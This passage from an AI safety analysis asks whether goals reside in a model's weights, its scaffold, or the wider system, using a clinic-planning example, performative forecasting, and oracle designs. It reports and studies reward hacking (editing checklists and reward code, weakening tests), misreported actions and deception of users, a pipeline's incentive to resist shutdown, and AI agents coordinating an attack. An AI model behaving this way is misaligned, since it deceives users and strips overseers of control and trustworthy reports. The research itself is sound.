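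Events since 2012 are less decisive about whether a tool in Karnofsky's sense is possible. He limited his argument to systems whose programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. The chess transformer fits this description, but Leela's policy network fits it less well because it does any looking ahead inside a single pass. Language models are more like Leela's network. Their developers didn't write the calculation as a distinct step, so they can't inspect it in the way Karnofsky imagined.

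A developer who only lets people read a language model's text has removed most of its actuators. But Karnofsky's tools were safer than boxed oracles because they lacked motivation, and he thought this would follow from how programmers wrote the software. LawZero is trying to achieve the same lack of motivation through training.

### If having a goal requires being able to act

Some theories tie goals so closely to action that a disconnected AI couldn't have goals. What MacDermott and colleagues call the standard theory of agency defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, which we explain by citing mental states such as goals. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. If a system has only one possible action, we can predict its behavior perfectly without mentioning goals.

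MacDermott and colleagues build a similar idea into their measure, MEG. They prove that MEG is zero for any outcome the system's decisions can't affect, and they consider this a property a good measure should have. This holds even when the system has many available actions. Suppose a model prints a score from 1 to 100 on a sheet of paper that goes straight into a shredder. No score makes the clinic more likely to open, so assuming that the model wants it to open doesn't help us predict which score it will print.

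There is a good argument that a model without actuators has no goals. An engineer could connect the model's high scores to a program that funds clinics or to one that closes them. Until someone chooses which program to connect, there may be no fact about which outcome the model favours.

This seems right for a model that gives accurate estimates, because any direction has to come from the wiring. It seems wrong for the model that returned 0.62, then 0.72, then 0.45, because those scores got the clinic funded under three different rules, one of which reversed the meaning of a high score. The model's preference for funding therefore didn't depend on any particular wiring.

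Someone who ties goals to action also has to explain what happens when a system gets a tool later. Suppose a model has no way to act on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer gives it an email account without changing its weights, and it starts pressing for the clinic, trying a new approach whenever one fails. It is implausible that the account created the goal if the same account has no such effect on another model. A better explanation is that the goal belongs to the new system of model and account, and that on Monday the model had only a disposition to pursue the clinic once it could act. This explanation is consistent, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call that disposition a goal.

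But the definition of "goal" affects how useful a no-goals claim is. If goals require the ability to act, a developer can make the claim true by disconnecting the system's actuators, and it may become false as soon as someone reconnects them. This definition is most convincing for a system that could never act, which is hard to guarantee for software because anyone with a copy of the weights can connect the model to an email account.

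## A model with tools, memory and a controlling program

An engineer who gives the clinic model an email account also has to write a program that determines when the model runs, what input it gets and what happens to its output. Even a very short such program can pursue an outcome using a model that only makes estimates.

### Choosing actions from predictions

The program starts with a task text, "open the clinic by June", which the engineer translates into an outcome G, that the clinic is open on 1 June. The first builder has gone bankrupt, and the program has a list of three possible responses. It can wait for another firm to take over the builder's contracts, hire a second builder, or lease a smaller building that needs less work. The budget allows only one of these.

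For each action a, the program asks the predictor how probable G is if the program takes that action, given the notes in its memory m. It then chooses

a\* = the action with the highest Q(G | do(a), m),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. A tool carries out the action, for example by sending an email. The program adds the result to its memory and goes back to the list of actions.

The "do" means the question is what would happen if the program took the action, which can differ from what usually happens when someone takes it. Suppose 80% of the second builder's clinics have opened on time, mostly because only wealthy towns can afford this builder. Its chance of finishing our clinic on time might be 55%, and a program that used the 80% would overestimate that chance. Bengio and colleagues intend their Predictor to answer questions about such interventions.

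In the first round, the predictor returns 0.20 for waiting, 0.55 for the second builder and 0.40 for the smaller building. The program writes to the second builder, who asks for twice the budget. The program records this and queries the predictor again. The estimates are now 0.15, 0.10 and 0.35, so the program leases the smaller building. The pipeline passes the working test for opening the clinic because it switched to another route.

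### Reversing the rule

Suppose the engineer changes "highest" to "lowest" and changes nothing else. In the first round, the program chooses to wait. A larger firm then takes over the bankrupt builder's contracts, which raises the estimate for waiting to 0.70. The program stops waiting and leases the smaller building, which now has the lowest estimate.

| Action | First round | Second round under "highest" | Second round under "lowest" |
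|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a new firm | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Hire the second builder | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lease the smaller building | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both programs use the same weights, and the estimates are equally accurate. But one program works to open the clinic by June, while the other works to keep it closed and stops waiting just when waiting starts to help. Both lease the smaller building in the second round, for opposite reasons, so we can't tell from that action alone which goal a pipeline has.

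When the predictor is accurate, then, the rule sets the pipeline's goal, and an auditor can learn more by reading the rule than by watching the program run. A third rule, "choose the action whose estimate is closest to 0.5", would have hired the second builder and then leased the smaller building, as "highest" did. The two rules would choose differently only later, perhaps when one action's estimate reached 0.9 and another's was 0.5. An auditor who saw only the first two rounds couldn't tell which of the two rules the program used, but could find out by reading one line of code.

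In LawZero's design, Bengio and colleagues want to confine any agency the system needs to explicit code that people can audit, which is much of the design's appeal. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes the design as requiring any selection outside the Predictor to follow criteria that someone wrote down in advance.

But reversing the rule doesn't show that the predictor's errors serve no goal. Suppose the weights favour outcomes in which the second builder gets work. The correct probabilities are 0.20 for waiting, 0.50 for the second builder and 0.52 for the smaller building, and the predictor returns 0.54 for the second builder while getting the others right. Under "highest", the program hires the second builder, which lowers the clinic's chances by only two percentage points. Under "lowest", the program chooses to wait, because a small error can't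 bring 0.50 below 0.20. A tester who checked only that the reversed rule led to a bad choice for the clinic would find nothing wrong.

A better test is to check the errors in close decisions. Suppose the rule is "lowest", and the two worst options are the second builder and the smaller building, with accurate scores of 0.50 and 0.48. A predictor that just overrates the second builder returns 0.54 for it, and the program leases the smaller building. A predictor with the goal of getting the builder hired would return about 0.46, to make the builder's score the lowest. An error that changes sign with the rule is evidence of a goal in the weights, as it was when the engineer reversed the funding rule. The test can miss such a goal if the predictor can't tell which rule is in force. If training gave it this goal under "highest" and its input doesn't mention the change, it will keep overrating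 the builder.

### What memory, a standing task and feedback add

The standing task keeps G fixed from round to round, so the program tries again after a failure. Without a standing task, the program would answer one request and stop. It would write to the second builder and do nothing about the refusal until someone asked again.

Without memory, every round would start from the same description of the clinic, which does not include a builder's refusal. The predictor would return 0.55 for the second builder each time, and the program would send the same email every week. A chess network avoids this problem because the board shows the effects of earlier moves.

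A program could also record its actions without checking their results. Suppose the clinic needs a lease, a permit and a builder, and each attempt to get one of them succeeds 70% of the time. Without checking, the program completes the whole plan in 0.7³, or 34%, of cases. If it detects each failure in time to try once more, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole plan 75% of the time. Feedback more than doubles the pipeline's chance of reaching its goal, even though the weights and the rule are unchanged.

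*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* defines functional agency as the ability to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. In the clinic pipeline, the rule generates the actions, the predictor represents the outcomes, and memory and feedback make adaptation possible, but no part does all three. The definition requires autonomy only about means, so the pipeline can meet it even though an engineer supplied the objective.

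Feedback can improve a language model's answers too. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models all their earlier answers to a task, with a numerical reward for each. The answers improved over the rounds, even when the same model supplied the rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a well-built agent loop structurally identical to reinforcement learning, with the accumulated text changing instead of the weights. But an engineer can undo what the loop has learned by deleting the memory file.

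### Reward hacking with fixed weights

A loop that raises a score may do so in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. They first studied it mainly in training, where the weights change. In 2024, several groups found that it can also happen while the weights stay fixed.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both an author and a judge, starting with 23 human-written college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, which gave 92 series of essays for GPT-3.5 and another 92 for GPT-4. Three human annotators rated each essay using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two essays from one series.

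With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Another GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and did not influence the rewriting, gave scores that stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as a judge. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

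Pan and colleagues also summarise a concurrent study by a different group, in which a loop made tweets more engaging and also more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect that the loop wasn't measuring, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and the humans were meant to measure the same thing.

A loop can also produce behaviour that almost never appears in a single attempt. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models a checklist of research tasks, some of them unfinished. A model could get a high reward only by editing the checklist so that the work looked complete. After a low-scoring attempt, the program showed the model its reward and prompted it to reflect on how to do better. The smallest model, gpt-4o-mini, edited the checklist in 2% of 512 such runs but in none of 10,000 single attempts. Reflection raised the rate for other models from just above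 zero to as much as 97%.

These figures show that testing a model on single attempts, even 10,000 of them, can miss what the same weights will do in a loop. They don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because McKee-Reid and colleagues chose tasks that an honest model couldn't win. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on its successful attempts from a series of such tasks. In two of three repetitions, the fine-tuned model occasionally edited the code that calculated its own reward, even without a loop.

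Newer models have similar problems. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 184 programming problems with a few example tests each, and swapped the expected answers of two of the tests so that no correct program could pass them. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program, for up to eight turns. All six models solved fewer problems after revising than at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved from turn to turn when the tests were right, kept getting worse when some were wrong. GPT-5 tended to alternate between breaking its program to satisfy a wrong test and repairing it when a correct test failed.

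Chen and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but some of it may be honest error. For most of the models, the most common failure was solving a different problem from the one given, apparently because the model took the incorrect test as evidence that it had misread the instructions. A person might make the same mistake. But writing code that recognises a particular test and prints the expected answer looks much more like pursuing a score.

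*Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a language model writes software tests, runs them and repairs any that fail. The model often repaired a failing test by weakening it, for example so that it checked whether a result existed instead of whether it was correct. The loop was supposed to produce rigorous tests, but its feedback only measured whether the tests ran and passed.

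In all these loops, the program supplies a score and repeatedly prompts the model for improvements, and the weights determine how the model responds. Changing either the program or the weights can change the result. McKee-Reid and colleagues added a loop without changing the weights. Chen and colleagues kept their loop fixed and trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, further on programming problems, which raised its number of reward-hacking errors from 229 to 855. When that training included examples with wrong tests, the number fell to 85. A pipeline's tendency to pursue a score can therefore come from its code and its weights together, even when only the code defines the score.

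### Different programs around the same model

Many researchers have changed the program around a model while keeping the model fixed, mostly to measure capability. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard program and 99.9% with a program that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) mentions an earlier gap of similar size, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% or 62.2% on a set of software problems, depending on how much effort went into getting its best performance. It also cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which the models' ranking stayed stable, although their absolute scores became harder to predict.

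A better scaffold could make a pipeline much more likely to achieve its goal, but we can't infer the goal from these scores. A clinic pipeline that scored 99.9% on a planning benchmark could be using either "highest" or "lowest".

The scaffold can also affect which method a model uses. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 62% with another. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 1% and 56%. The task stayed the same, so a model's usual way of pursuing a task may reflect its scaffold more than its weights.

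The effect of a scaffold can also depend on the model inside it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds, and trained coders rated 180 transcripts for how well the model helped users check its answers. A scaffold with explicit instructions to give such help raised one model's ratings to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's.

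Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe two imaginary medical assistants with identical weights. One answers a question about drug interactions directly, while a program makes the other ask about allergies and current medicines first. Testing the weights alone could not show which assistant a hospital had installed. They conclude that claims about alignment should specify the level at which the evidence was collected. Their experiment measured help with checking, not goals, but their reasoning also applies to goals.

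A similar experiment could test for goals directly by running two sets of weights under both the "highest" and "lowest" rules. If one set keeps bringing about the same outcome under both, such as work for a particular builder, those weights probably have a goal of their own.

### When the model writes its own subtasks

The engineer wrote the clinic program's list of actions, but many agents have no such list. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) sorts coding agents partly by what drives their main loop. The user drives it in Aider, ordinary code in AutoCodeRover, and the language model in OpenHands. The claim that the goal is only in the code is easiest to defend for agents like AutoCodeRover.

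Suppose a language model writes the list of possible actions, and the program still chooses the one with the highest estimate. If the model never lists leasing the smaller building, the program can't choose it. A model that consistently left out one kind of option could influence what the pipeline does, even if the predictor was accurate and the rule for choosing hadn't changed.

The model might also write subtasks. For example, opening the clinic requires planning permission, so the model writes "get planning permission" and the program runs the same loop with this as its new G. The line of code that chooses actions hasn't changed, but G is now a variable that the model fills in. An auditor who reads the code learns only that the program pursues whatever G contains. To find out what G contains, the auditor has to read the program's memory, perhaps while it is running.

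*AI Safety* (2026) describes LawZero's Scientist AI as having its agency in an external scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. Ordinary code can pick the highest of three numbers, but it is hard to see how it could develop a plan for opening a clinic. A learned model would probably have to do that, which would then require a separate claim that its weights have no goals.

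*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* warns that a person's original instructions constrain subtasks less as the chain of subtasks grows. For example, if each subtask serves the one above it with probability 0.95, and failures are independent, a chain of ten serves the original task with probability 0.60. The permission subtask could lead to "win over the planning officer", then to "find out what the officer wants", and eventually to a bribe.

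An engineer could prevent some of this drift by scoring every subtask against the original G. But a subtask can serve G and still be dangerous. Suppose the clinic has a 0.46 chance of opening if the program runs until June and a 0.20 chance if someone switches it off first, and there is a 5% chance that someone will. The clinic's chance of opening is then 0.95 × 0.46 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.447. A subtask that always prevented the shutdown, without otherwise reducing the clinic's chance, would raise this to 0.46. Under the "highest" rule, the program would choose that subtask, because any increase is enough.

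In this example, the pipeline resists shutdown even though the predictor is accurate and nothing in its weights favours staying on. Using a predictor without goals doesn't remove the pipeline's incentive to stay on. The engineer has to remove it in the scaffold, for example by leaving actions that resist shutdown off the list or adding a guardrail.

So the claim that the goal is only in the code holds for a program with a fixed list, a fixed G and an accurate predictor. Once a model writes the subtasks, its weights may still have no goal, but we can no longer establish that by reading the code.

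We could get some evidence by asking the model to write subtasks for opening the clinic and for keeping it closed, then looking for any that appear in both lists. Some, such as getting a larger budget, will be useful either way. But a shared subtask that makes success less likely probably comes from the weights. It could still be a habit rather than a goal. To tell which, we would have to block the subtask and see whether the model finds another way to the same result.

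### Many copies exchanging messages

A developer can run many copies of a model at once, each with its own instructions and memory. Suppose the health service and the second builder use separate copies to negotiate a price with each other. The health service's copy pushes the price down, and the builder's copy pushes it up. Since their weights are identical, the difference between their goals must come from their instructions and memories.

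We can draw a boundary around each copy with its instructions and memory, or around the whole group with its messages. In the bargaining example, each copy has a goal for the price, but the pair may have none, because the price could end up anywhere between their limits. Other groups have more of a goal than their members do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* gives an example in which one agent divides up a task and assigns part of it to another. Each agent chooses only how to do its own job, but the pair also sets some of its own goals. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent.

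Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is more hopeful about such systems. It argues that very capable AI could take the form of many services that each do a bounded task, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services. People could then have general capabilities without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. Drexler argued that a system of services isn't equivalent to one agent maximising its own utility.

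Drexler is right that a collection of services isn't automatically an agent. A service that estimates building costs and another that drafts letters don't pursue any outcome together if a person decides when to use each. But the clinic pipeline also consists of bounded services, one that estimates a probability and another that sends an email, and a short loop with a standing task is enough to turn them into a system that pursues an outcome. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on what each service can do, who connects the services, and whether any task outlasts a single request.

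Messages can also spread a behavior from one copy to another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how methods of gaming a score spread between agents that write code. In some cases, an agent's submitted code contained such a trick, but its written reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate. Removing the copy that first found a trick wouldn't remove the trick from messages the others had already read. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes recent incidents, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents coordinated toward goals nobody had specified.

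Having copies of one predictor check each other is also of limited use, because they all make the same error when they receive the same question. If ten different predictors made independent errors of about 0.04, their average would typically be off by only about 0.013, whereas the average of ten copies would still be off by 0.04. If the weights favour the second builder, all ten copies do. Pan and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their essay experiment, where the author and the judge were the same model and may have exploited the same mistaken shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave open whether it still holds when several interact.

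## The system together with its users

An engineer wanted a clinic and wrote a program to get one, so it is natural to say that the goal is the engineer's and the program only carries it out. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) calls this an old reflex, the view that software can't have goals and that any goal belongs solely to the human operator.

We can test the view by changing what the operator wants. When the engineer changed "highest" to "lowest", the same weights helped keep the clinic closed, so the direction came from the engineer. Levine thinks the reflex is right for calculators and compilers. They would pass this test easily, since a calculator adds up a charity's accounts the same way it adds up a swindler's.

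The view fails when a system pursues something that no operator asked for. Levine's example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI agent, rather than a person, gave hundreds of other AI agents the goal of hacking the site. Even if people had started those agents for purposes of their own, knowing those purposes wouldn't have let anyone predict that the agents would attack a company.

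It can also fail when all the software works as intended. Users bring their own goals, but the outcome depends on how their reactions combine, and it may be one that none of them chose. This can happen when someone publishes a forecast.

### A forecast that makes itself true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Such effects can make a prediction come true or make it wrong (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

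*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.95 if the AI's published forecast is above 0.5, because the forecast frightens readers, and 0.40 otherwise.

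We can measure the forecast's accuracy by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 if the run happens and 3.00 if it doesn't. Since announcing 0.95 makes the probability of a run 0.95, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20.

| Announced figure | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss |
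|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Printing 0.10 or 0.70 would be inaccurate, but 0.40 and 0.95 are both self-consistent, meaning that each is exactly right once people have read it. The facts about the bank don't determine which of those two the newspaper should print, and whatever selects one of them steers the outcome.

Suppose the newspaper tests two forecasters, each on 100 banks like this one. One always announces 0.40, and about 40 of its banks suffer runs. The other always announces 0.95, and about 95 of its banks do. The second forecaster has the lower log loss, so if the newspaper chooses by log loss, it will keep the one that causes about 55 more runs. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find both well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes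 a more general version, in which predictors shape the data and still make predictions that no feasible computation can tell apart from the true outcomes.

Selection for accuracy favours predictable outcomes, whether or not they are runs. At a calmer bank, a reassuring forecast might reduce the chance of a run to 0.05, while a figure above one half would raise it to 0.60. The expected losses are again about 0.20 and 0.67, but the lower one now comes from announcing 0.05. A forecaster that minimised its loss across both kinds of bank would cause runs at the first kind and prevent them at the calmer kind. It would pass the working test for keeping events predictable, although nobody at the newspaper wanted that.

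Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example has three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected log loss is about 0.33 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.67 for 0.6. They prove that a forecaster who chooses the self-consistent forecast with the best expected score will never choose one that lies between two others. This holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs when forecasts don't affect events.

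A forecaster may even score best by announcing a probability it knows to be wrong. Adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is about 0.722, with an expected squared error of 0.2006. Announcing 0.75 makes the true probability 0.725, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.2000. In simulations of simple random worlds, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors larger than 5 to 10% were common.

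Developers can avoid rewarding influence by repeatedly fitting the forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, while holding those outcomes fixed during each adjustment. Under suitable conditions, the forecast settles on a self-consistent figure that depends on where it started. In the example with three such figures, a forecast starting at 0.55 moves down to 0.1, and one starting at 0.65 moves up to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues think this would probably be safer, because nothing optimises the choice among self-consistent figures for a goal. Alternatively, a person could make that choice, or developers could use a fixed rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future.

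An accidental choice can still have bad consequences. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods of this kind settle on the model with the highest loss on the outcomes the model itself produces. But the starting figure was set before anyone knew which outcome it would favour, and it doesn't change when circumstances do, so it affects the outcome without being a goal.

### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

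Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed removing the incentive to influence readers by building a "counterfactual oracle", which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure event", in which the answer goes to an automatic system instead of the users, and the system later scores it against what happened. If there is no erasure event, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone sees the answer.

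The oracle's reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for giving the answer o when the true value is F. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that an erasure event occurs.

But the answer may be wrong once people read it. Suppose rumours about the bank are already spreading, and the chance of a run is 0.60 if no forecast appears. The oracle answers 0.60, the newspaper prints it, and the chance rises to 0.95, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause a run.

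Armstrong and O'Rorke saw this kind of error when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have matched the resulting profit. The network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody read.

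A system's predictions can be useful because they change what its users do. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For example, residents who ask about a flood want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can act to prevent it.

The method has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasure events, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, 500 training examples require 50,000 questions, and users never see the 500 erased answers. The questions also need answers that an automatic system can check. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when nobody has seen the answer. Users also cannot put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because if the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe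 a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasure events happen only inside the oracle's planning model. Users would then lose no real answers, but the oracle would presumably depend more on how accurately that model describes a world without readers.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. This wouldn't help the bank, because even a list of only "yes" and "no" includes an answer that could start a run. They warn against questions of this kind, where the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

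### Retraining on what users do

The boundary widens further if developers retrain a model on how people react to it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a news recommender can get better at predicting clicks either by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be present without affecting what the system does.

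Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program cooperates or defects in each round against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point immediately but lowers its reward in the next round by one point. The programs learned only from their immediate rewards, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for a higher reward in the next round, although the game's rewards had not changed. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced the same behaviour in three of five runs without this selection.

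Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose readers became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, and more or less loyal depending on whether they liked the top story. Adding population-based training made the recommender's accuracy rise faster. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the audience usually narrowed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. Because the researchers built these reactions into the simulation, the results aren't evidence of how real readers behave. They do show that changing how developers select models can increase a model's effect on its users, even if the measure of accuracy stays the same.

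The selection process can also have a goal that no single version of the model has. Suppose the health service trains five versions of the clinic model each year, gives each to a different committee, and bases next year's models on the one whose committee was most satisfied. Each version overrates or underrates every plan by a fixed amount. At first committees like good news, so the selected versions overrate plans by 0.05. Then several clinics fail, committees start to value caution, and within a few years the selected versions underrate plans by 0.05.

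None of these versions adapted to its committee. Anyone who tested this year's weights would find a constant error, which is not a goal in the working sense. But the series of versions changed with the committees' tastes and kept them satisfied, so the series passes the test for having the goal of satisfying them.

Training can also put such a goal into the weights. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, talk to simulated users who gave its answers a thumbs up or down. They retrained it on this feedback and repeated the process. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if they wanted to. When a booking tool returned an error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

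In another version of the therapy experiment, only a vulnerable subset of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from background information and gave the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. It gave the two groups different answers but was aiming for a thumbs up from both, and it would keep doing so after retraining stopped. The trained weights therefore pass the working test for having the goal of winning approval.

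These manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. But the users in the experiment were language models, and Williams and colleagues had made the vulnerable ones sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The results show what training on approval can do when the feedback is easy to exploit, but not how often this happens in practice.

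### Evidence from recent models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Training on people's ratings could produce this behaviour, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. However, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that such training strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational and cannot separate the possible causes.

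Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training to find where sycophancy originates. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and, after a correct answer, replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training changed its answer more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally confident. The released models changed more than half of the answers they had been least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most confident in.

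Training on approval does not explain well why the models gave in. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most after the first stage of further training, when they learn from example answers, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues also found that base models, which had not yet been trained on ratings of their answers, already deferred to claims in the question and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Some sycophancy therefore comes from imitating human text.

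*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than usual. Such conversations appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

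In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this suggests that an incentive exists, because a version of Claude that distorted users' judgement more often might get better ratings. It doesn't show that any version pursued the incentive. Sharma and colleagues did find that a preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favour honest, harmless answers. A developer who used those scores could unintentionally strengthen this behaviour. But developers are also part of the loop and can interrupt it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

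### A committee that funds what no member wants

A group of people can also pursue something that none of them wants. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents in their own right, partly because a group's judgements needn't match its members' judgements in any simple way.

For example, suppose the clinic committee has three members and funds a plan only if it is likely to succeed, the town needs it and the health service can afford it. The members vote on each condition separately.

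| | Likely to succeed? | Needed? | Affordable? | Would fund it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each question gets two votes in favour, so the committee funds the clinic. Yet all three members think it should not.

A single vote like this is only an odd result. But suppose the rules also forbid the committee from reopening its decision and require it to replace any builder who withdraws. If a builder goes bankrupt, Ana, Ben and Carla vote honestly on a replacement, and they do the same if the replacement withdraws. The committee keeps finding ways to open a clinic that every member opposes, so it passes the working test for having the goal of opening it.

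Suppose the rules let the clinic model's score settle the question of success, with anything above 0.6 counting as "yes". The clinic scores 0.62 and goes ahead, but a score of 0.58 would have stopped it. The model may be perfectly accurate, and the engineer who maintains it may have no opinion about clinics. Whoever wrote the rules presumably wanted sound decisions rather than this clinic. We can't find an operator whose goal the committee is carrying out.

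Levine worries about the same problem on a larger scale. Companies, states and armies stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they consist of humans. If AI agents did most of their work, the institutions' goals might drift away from what people value.

### Does every product have a goal?

If the boundary can include users, every product may seem to become part of a system with a goal. For example, a carpenter using a hammer to put up a shelf tries another nail when one bends, so the carpenter and the hammer together pass the working test for having the goal of putting up a shelf.

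This is true but uninteresting, because the carpenter has the same goal without the hammer. It is more useful to ask whether a system pursues anything its users didn't bring to it, which we can test by changing the users. If we give the hammer to someone who wants the shelf taken down, the person and hammer together will take it down. Williams and colleagues' simulated users wanted different things, such as train tickets or encouragement to steal, but the chatbot kept changing its answers to win their approval.

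A product can also have a large effect on its users without giving the combined system a new goal. Suppose any clinic succeeds 70% of the time with funding and 20% without it. The first clinic model happens to score mobile clinics at 0.65 and permanent ones at 0.55, so the committee funds only the mobile ones. Developers train the next model on the results, and it scores mobile clinics at 0.70 and permanent ones at 0.20. Mobile clinics then replace permanent ones across the region, although no one preferred them and they are no better.

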